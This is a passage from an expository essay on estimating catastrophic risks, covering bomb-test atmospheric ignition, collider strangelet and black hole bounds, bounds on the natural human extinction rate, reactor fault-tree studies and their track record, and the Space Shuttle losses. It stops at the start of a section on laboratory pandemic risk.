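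A bomb falls far short of that. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, and nitrogen nuclei rarely fuse at that temperature. The heat would also have to fill a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because too much energy would escape from a smaller one as particles left it. Heating just the nuclei in that ball to 10 MeV would take the energy of about 24,000 megatons of TNT, or more than a million bombs of the size tested in 1945.

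The report still ended cautiously. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller later sounded more certain. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes him as saying that Konopinski "did prove" that even a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean.

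Experimental support came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made them, recalled that nobody had told him directly why the data mattered.

### The "three in a million" figure

In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton said that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

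Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which such a figure could be derived. The safety factor is a ratio of energies, and to turn it into a probability one would have to estimate how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities" and is simply impossible.

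It is also unclear whether Compton ever gave the figure. Kent thinks he probably did, because Compton never corrected Buck's article. Ball notes that many of the quotations in the interview match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and that Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Compton's silence is weak evidence that he used the figure and no evidence that anybody calculated it. But if he did set a limit in advance, he went further than the physicists who assessed the first of the two colliders.

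### Natural collisions as trials

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, before it opened, newspapers asked whether it could destroy the Earth. Physicists paid most attention to a scenario involving strange matter, a hypothetical material that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. Kent lists five conditions, all of which would have to hold:

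1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Small lumps of it, called strangelets, can be stable with a negative charge.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce such strangelets.
4. A strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it down.
5. It then fuses with ordinary nuclei and keeps growing until it has consumed the planet.

There are good theoretical reasons to reject the first three. But physicists also wanted an argument that relied less on theory, and they found one in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies than any collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 against vacuum decay, a hypothetical catastrophe in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light.

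Robert Jaffe and three colleagues, in a review that they revised in 2000, applied the argument to the Moon, which has survived cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. The calculation works much like the zero-failure bound. Suppose the Moon has been through R times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in its planned ten years. If RHIC has a small chance p of making a killer strangelet, the expected number made on the Moon is pR, and the chance that the Moon survived is

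e^(−pR).

On the most cautious assumptions, R was about 100,000. Jaffe and colleagues set their bound at a RHIC risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies one expected strangelet on the Moon. Kent notes that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level of risk, so its survival is hardly evidence against it. The usual 95% standard requires three expected strangelets and gives a weaker bound of 3 in 100,000.

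Other assumptions gave bounds of 2 in a million and 2 in 100 billion. The bounds depend heavily on the strangelet's speed. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast, which makes it less likely to react with the matter around it. A head-on collision in RHIC could produce a much slower one.

Arnon Dar and colleagues (1999) dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The strangelets would then destroy those stars, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how many strangelets there can be. This gave an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 500 million per year of running RHIC, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. For a slow catastrophe, in which the Earth would take up to a billion years to disappear, the ten-year bound was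 1 in 500,000.

Both groups misread their own bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound of 1 in 500 million per year allows one expected catastrophe over that time, and a 63% chance of at least one. In their first draft, Jaffe and colleagues gave a weaker bound of about 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected.

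Kent later guessed at how the mistake arose. If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000) on the first draft's figures, which looks reassuring. But the risk multiplies the exponent, so if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been 37%.

### How small is small enough?

Kent's main objection was that even the correct bounds were far too weak for the stakes. He multiplied each bound by the world population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk equaled the bound.

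| Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Jaffe, most cautious) | 60,000 |
| 2 in a million (Jaffe, intermediate) | 12,000 |
| 1 in 50 million (Dar, main bound) | 120 |
| 2 in 100 billion (Jaffe, least cautious) | 0.12 |

Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because societies are normally averse to risk and killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one.

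He also compared the bounds with existing safety rules. For nuclear waste sites, Britain's radiation protection board wanted the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people reduced to below 1 in a million per year. If the limit is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, the equivalent limit for killing 6 billion is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Dar's main bound is about two million times higher. Counting the future people who would never be born, assuming humanity could otherwise last another billion years at its present size, lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

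Alvaro de Rújula, who led the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That is a poor answer, since expected loss is a standard measure in risk analysis. Jaffe and colleagues gave a better one in their revised review, where they declined to say what risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments against strangelets. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but he objects that RHIC had already received its authorisation, partly because of the first draft, and that as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought it again.

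Others told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. He partly agrees, but a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it smaller, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN favoured an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Dar's main bound of 2 in a billion narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, because people who already face a natural danger should not have to accept an avoidable one as well. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

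Kent is right that the bounds could not reassure anyone by themselves. But this does not show that RHIC was dangerous, and he says himself that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. It is also hard to see how any single argument could be reliable enough to establish his own limit of 10⁻¹⁵. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe, and his limit is a billion times lower than that.

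### Why survival can mislead

The cosmic-ray argument had another weakness, which neither group noticed. Observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so even if planets were constantly being wiped out, the few survivors would look back on billions of quiet years, just as people on Earth do. This observation selection leaves a gap in the historical record, which Beard and colleagues call an "anthropic shadow". They add that most estimates of catastrophic risk ignore it.

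Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) got around the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose some habitable planets form 4 billion years after the Big Bang and others 9 billion years after it, and that life takes equally long to produce scientists on each. If a catastrophe such as vacuum decay destroys any given region about once every billion years, a region's chance of lasting the extra 5 billion years is e^(−5), or 0.7%. Nearly all scientists would then live on planets that formed early. If catastrophes come only once every 100 billion years, the chance is 95%, and a late planet is almost as likely as an early one to have scientists.

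The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if catastrophes were frequent. Scientists could have found themselves on a planet that formed earlier, so the Earth's formation date is evidence of how often catastrophes happen, while its survival is not. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that Tegmark and Bostrom combined this approach with the analysis by Jaffe and colleagues and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year.

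That bound comes to about 0.06 expected deaths over ten years, which meets Kent's test of less than one expected death but is a thousand times weaker than his figure of 10⁻¹⁵. It depends on a model of how many planets formed at each time. When Tegmark and Bostrom published it, RHIC had already been running for five years with the flawed argument as the justification for its safety.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

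*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humans have already survived to bound their risk of extinction from all natural causes together. This bound includes undiscovered causes, which adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards could miss.

If the chance of extinction per year is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years.

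- If μ is 1 in 14,000, then μt is 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long is about 0.6 in a million.
- If μ is 1 in 87,000, then μt is 2.3, and the chance is about 10%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the more familiar 95% confidence level, the zero-failure bound for 200,000 trials would be about 1 in 67,000. Turning any of these bounds into a probability for the true rate would again require a prior.

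The bound gets tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that makes survival 10% likely | Annual risk that makes survival one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
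| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The lower rows need a stronger assumption, that earlier humans faced about the same risk of extinction as *Homo sapiens*.

Observation selection could also undermine this argument. If species take a very long time to develop science, any species that dates its own fossils will find a long record, even if the extinction rate is high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long this step takes. In the simplest, science arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the 1 in 87,000 bound weakens only to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction usually comes quickly, the rare species that develop science must do so quickly too, so they will find short records. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

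The bound fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. Every species that developed science would then have a long record of survival, so the record would provide no information about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because it requires near-certainty that science could not have come much earlier. They note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

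The result also agrees with evidence that is less open to this kind of bias. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has an extinction risk of at most about 2 in a million per year. The rock record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate. If each had been enough to wipe out humanity, the risk would be well above 1 in 87,000 per year. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

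None of this bounds the danger from new technology. The argument works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the period, and for most of the 200,000 years there were no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving that long even at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 35, so the bound is almost useless. Artificial general intelligence has no comparable record, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on judgement.

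The natural bound can still help assess risks that are partly natural. Suppose someone claims that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, because modern travel would spread it. If so, modern conditions must have raised the natural risk by a factor of at least 14, or at least 870 on the strictest bound. The person making the claim then has to explain what could have had such a large effect.

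### When the argument itself is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for model error. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

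Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Readers find the argument convincing but allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, they think the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

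According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Replacing the report's 1 in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total by only about 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues support the estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with data on retracted papers in medicine and biology. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is only a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted, which makes the figure too low, while physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a collider safety report gets more checking than most papers.

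They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. An error in theory is a mistake about the underlying science, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. An error in calculation can be as simple as the mix-up between metric and imperial units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999. An error in the model means the theory is right but the description of the case leaves out something important.

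The Castle Bravo test of 1954 is an example of model error. American physicists expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers worked in a mature science and knew the stakes, but they were still wrong by a factor of two to four. An equally large error in the fusion rate could have eliminated the atmospheric safety factor at 10 MeV, where it was below 3. At the temperatures that bombs actually reach, the safety factor was large enough to absorb such an error, so a large margin gives some protection against model error.

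Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. The argument for Dar and colleagues' strangelet bound has about 30 steps. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far larger than the bound itself.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. That is true in general, but when a report claims 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher. A second objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's 1 in a billion should stand,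 the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

The least certain input is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Small changes in opinion about it can completely change the answer, as these variations on the example show.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk, where the report says 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
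| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |

The last row shows how safety researchers can make progress without settling that question. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. Kent warns that the cosmic-ray bounds also rely on some theoretical assumptions, so a surprise in the theory of strange matter might undermine both the bounds and the theoretical arguments.

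Giddings and Mangano (2008) used several arguments to respond to critics who feared that the LHC would create black holes. They first argued that, under several theories, any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that were wrong, they argued, a stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably keep its electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped many of these black holes and survived, which would show that they are harmless.

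Their last argument assumed that both of these were wrong, and that black holes are stable and lose their charge. In some versions of the theory, such a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left. In the versions where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers observe very old ones. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

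Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety argument was enough. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the argument was flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, P(X|not A), would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming that. A physicist could reply that the LHC only repeats what cosmic rays do all the time, and that a mistake in one paper would not make a disaster at all likely. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in a million, the same calculation gives less than one expected death.

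## Reactor accidents: probabilities checked against the record

Unlike colliders, nuclear reactors have had accidents that can test estimates of their risk. In 1975 American engineers forecast how often a reactor core would melt, and reactors have since run long enough to compare that forecast with what happened.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release large amounts of radioactivity. The first major American study of such accidents, published in 1957, concentrated on how bad they could be. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the 1957 study found that a loss of coolant, combined with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts,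 who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

### Fault trees and event trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in 1975 and that October published a much more detailed estimate, the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400. About 60 people worked on it over three years, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Commercial reactors of the types they studied had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the zero-failure bound could go no lower than 1.5% per year. Rasmussen's team therefore used decomposition, which splits one uncertain event into steps, each with a probability conditional on the steps before it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems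 in AI Risk Modeling*, call the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen, so analysts multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate means any one failure is enough, so analysts add the probabilities if they are small. The team illustrates this with a loss of electricity to a plant's safety systems, which need alternating current (AC) to run and direct current (DC) to switch on.

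- AND gate: AC power fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. If the chances are 0.02 and 0.05, the chance of losing AC power is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.
- OR gate: the safety systems lose electricity if either AC or DC power fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the total is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

The figures in the second step are the team's, and those for the grid and the generators are invented to match them.

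An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches according to whether each safety system works. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks, which the team expected about once in 10,000 reactor-years. If the electricity also fails, which has a probability of 0.002, so does everything that depends on it, and the core melts. The probability of that path is 0.0001 × 0.002, or 0.2 in a million per reactor-year. The core can also melt if the electricity works but the emergency cooling fails. If the cooling has a 1% chance of failing, this second path adds about 1 in a million, bringing the total for this kind of accident to about 1.2 in a million.

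The real trees were far larger. About 130,000 accident sequences were possible in theory, but most made no physical sense, such as those in which pumps ran without electricity. Removing these left about 650 for the pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two designs. The team kept the 78 that contributed most to the probability of each size of radioactive release.

Reactors had not run long enough to show how often each valve or pump failed, so the engineers also used records from coal, oil and chemical plants. For many of the resulting failure rates, the highest plausible value was 10 or 100 times the lowest. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated each system's failure probability, which gave a range for that probability.

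The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The figure was 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the pressurised-water reactor and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the boiling-water reactor. They thought the true rate would almost certainly not exceed an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300. Small leaks and routine disturbances, such as a loss of grid power, contributed much more to the risk than large pipe breaks, which accounted for about a tenth of it.

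In support of the upper bound, the team noted that commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. They took this to suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 14% chance of no such accident in 2,000 reactor-years, and the zero-failure bound is higher, at 1 in 670. The lower figure of 1 in 20,000 therefore rested almost entirely on the trees.

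### Common-cause failure

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is a single event or defect that disables several components at once, such as a flood reaching every pump or a technician setting every valve wrongly.

Suppose each pump in a cooling system has a 1% chance of failing, any one pump can cool the core, and a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all the pumps together. That shared cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves a 0.009 probability that a given pump fails independently. With two pumps, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108.

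| Number of pumps | All fail, assuming independence | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Assuming that pumps fail independently understates the risk about elevenfold with two pumps and a thousandfold with three. Adding the third pump barely reduces the risk, although the independence assumption implies a hundredfold reduction.

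Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and looked for shared causes at every stage. In 51 of the 78 main sequences, no more than one safety system had to fail, so dependence between systems could not affect them. Before discarding an unlikely sequence, the team also checked whether it would matter if a double or triple failure were as likely as a single one. They were confident enough to argue that "what if" questions about failures inside the plant need not be considered if they fell outside the team's event trees.

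A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final report, showed how hard such causes are to foresee. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's emergency systems together, and the operators had to improvise to keep the core cool.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised the method and called for its wider use. But the group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure that its error range was too narrow but could not say by how much.

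Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look too safe. The data were thin, the treatment of common causes was inadequate, and no one could prove that the trees included every important accident. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. When an input was uncertain, the team had often chosen a cautious value, as a regulator would. The team had also left out operators' ability to improvise, which had saved the core at Browns Ferry.

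The group most harshly criticized the Executive Summary, the part that most people read. It had put the yearly chance of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for meteorites. Lewis and colleagues found too little in it about how uncertain such figures were. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the uncertainty had been greatly understated.

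The NRC (1979) accepted the findings in a January policy statement. It withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but the study's probabilities could not be the main basis for a decision.

Others thought the study had exaggerated the danger. The regulatory staff who reviewed the 1974 draft for the NRC thought its accident probabilities were generally too high. After the Lewis review, Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. But it also argued that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13, which supports the criticism Lewis was surest of.

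### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped.

The accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had ranked both among the main sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Anyone who had used the study to set priorities would have worked on the right problems, whatever the true probability of such an accident was.

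The study's estimate of core-melt frequency looked worse. American reactors had run for only about 220 reactor-years since the study came out. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1%, and even at the upper bound it was only 6%. However, the period used in this calculation ends just after an accident, which makes almost any forecast look bad, so a longer record is a fairer test.

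Near misses are another source of evidence, and there are far more of them than accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the NRC screened 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Estimating an accident rate from these events still requires a model of what else could have gone wrong, so they are not an independent check on the trees.

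### The record since 1975

Both designs in the study are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. Two accidents have melted cores in commercial light-water reactors. One core melted at Three Mile Island, and three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl involved a Soviet design that the study did not cover.

The table compares the record through 2025 with the forecast of 1 in 20,000. The reactor-years are rounded estimates based on the number of plants operating each year. The 95% intervals treat the counted events as independent and the rate as constant.

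| Record since the study | Reactor-years | Events | Observed rate | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 4,900 | 1 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 880 | 22% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 15,000 | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100 | 17% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting melted cores | 15,000 | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 1,500 | 0.7% |
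| All power reactors, counting major accidents | 19,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 2,200 | 7% |

The last row includes Chernobyl but leaves out smaller accidents, such as the one in 1980 at the French gas-cooled reactor Saint-Laurent A2, where some fuel melted.

The observed American rate is four times higher than the forecast, but this does not refute the forecast, because with a single event the true rate could easily be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 1,000. The worldwide result depends on how one counts Fukushima. One earthquake and tsunami caused all three of its meltdowns, so they are closer to one event than to three. If they had been independent, the forecast would be hard to defend.

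At Fukushima, both power sources under the AND gate in the electricity example also failed through a common cause. The earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it triggered flooded the diesel generators. The flood also disabled DC supplies at two of the reactors. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes, floods and tidal waves, and concluded that safe design made them unlikely to affect the overall risk. That conclusion was about American sites, so Fukushima does not directly contradict it, but the accident supports the reviewers' doubts about earthquakes.

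The record is stronger evidence against lower estimates. If the core-melt rate had been 12 times lower than forecast, as Science Applications thought most likely for the study's results, the chance of two or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 500. If the rate had been one in a million per reactor-year, a figure often quoted at the time according to the NRC study, the chance would have been about 1 in 9,000.

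None of this shows that 1 in 20,000 was correct. The team examined one plant of each design and treated them as typical of the first 100 American reactors. They warned against applying the result to reactors in 2000, which they expected to be safer. The industry changed its training and equipment after Three Mile Island, so the rate has probably not been constant. American reactors have since run for about 4,650 reactor-years without another core melt, which gives a zero-failure bound of 1 in 1,550. This bound is consistent with either a large improvement since 1979 or no improvement.

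Later studies found failures that Rasmussen's team had missed or underrated. The NRC lists leaking pump seals and dependencies between systems among them in its 1990 assessment of five American plants. It also advises caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, because of the remaining uncertainties. Fault trees can only include failures that somebody has thought of. Failures are even harder to anticipate in AI systems, so Jackson and colleagues think the method needs adapting before anyone applies it to them.

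### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle gives a clearer result because it flew and failed often. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle *Challenger* during launch in January 1986. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures, and NASA's management gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

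*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 successful flights before it gave a zero-failure bound of about 12% on the risk per flight, so experience could not have justified management's figure. Feynman also cited the base rate for solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100.

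The shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011, and two were lost, the second being *Columbia* in 2003. That is a loss rate of 1.5%, or 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5%. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

This test is slightly unfair, because Feynman reported the estimates after the first loss, which may have influenced the engineers. If the first 25 flights are excluded, the chance of at least one loss in the remaining 110 was 67% by the engineers' estimate and 0.1% by management's. Before those flights, NASA had redesigned the booster joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger*, which should have lowered the risk and brought it closer to management's estimate.

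The Shuttle record can separate these two estimates because they differ a thousandfold. It could not tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 50.

### Six levels of uncertainty

A single number such as 1 in 20,000 does not show how much knowledge it is based on. In 1996 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, distinguished six levels at which a risk analysis can treat uncertainty. The top two use risk curves, which show the probability of exceeding each size of loss, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths.

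| Level | What the analyst provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of what could go wrong | A fault tree with no numbers |
| 1 | The worst case | The 3,400 deaths in the 1957 study |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The 1975 upper bound of 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 | A best estimate | The 1957 experts' one in a million; the 1975 core-melt figure; both Shuttle estimates; the observed accident rates |
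| 4 | One risk curve | The 1975 Executive Summary |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The NRC's 1990 study of five plants |

The last two levels differ in the kinds of uncertainty they show. A single curve can show the effects of chance, such as whether the wind blows towards a city on the day of an accident, but not disagreement among experts about how often pumps fail, because each opinion would produce a different curve. At level 5, the analyst draws many curves, and the distance between them shows how much is unknown.

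The 1975 study falls between levels 4 and 5. Rasmussen's team calculated low, middle and high probabilities for each size of radioactive release. But the graphs in the Executive Summary showed a single line for reactors, with a note that the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues thought the true uncertainty was larger, and more curves would not have fixed this if all of the curves relied on the same inadequate treatment of common causes.

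## Pandemics from laboratories and from AI-assisted attackers

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses also have an accident record, but it covers only the first step towards a pandemic. Researchers know roughly how often workers infect themselves, but they have to estimate how often such an infection would spread out of control and how many people it would kill. Two estimates from 2014 and 2015 used the same American accident reports and differed by a factor of 40 million.

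### Making bird flu more transmissible

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories altered the virus so that it spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which genetic changes health officials should watch for in wild strains. Ron Fouchier led one of the laboratories, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam.

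*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes what happened next. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US National Institutes of Health, asked both groups to hold back their papers in case an attacker could use the details. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly.

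In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and gave a rough three-step calculation of the risk.

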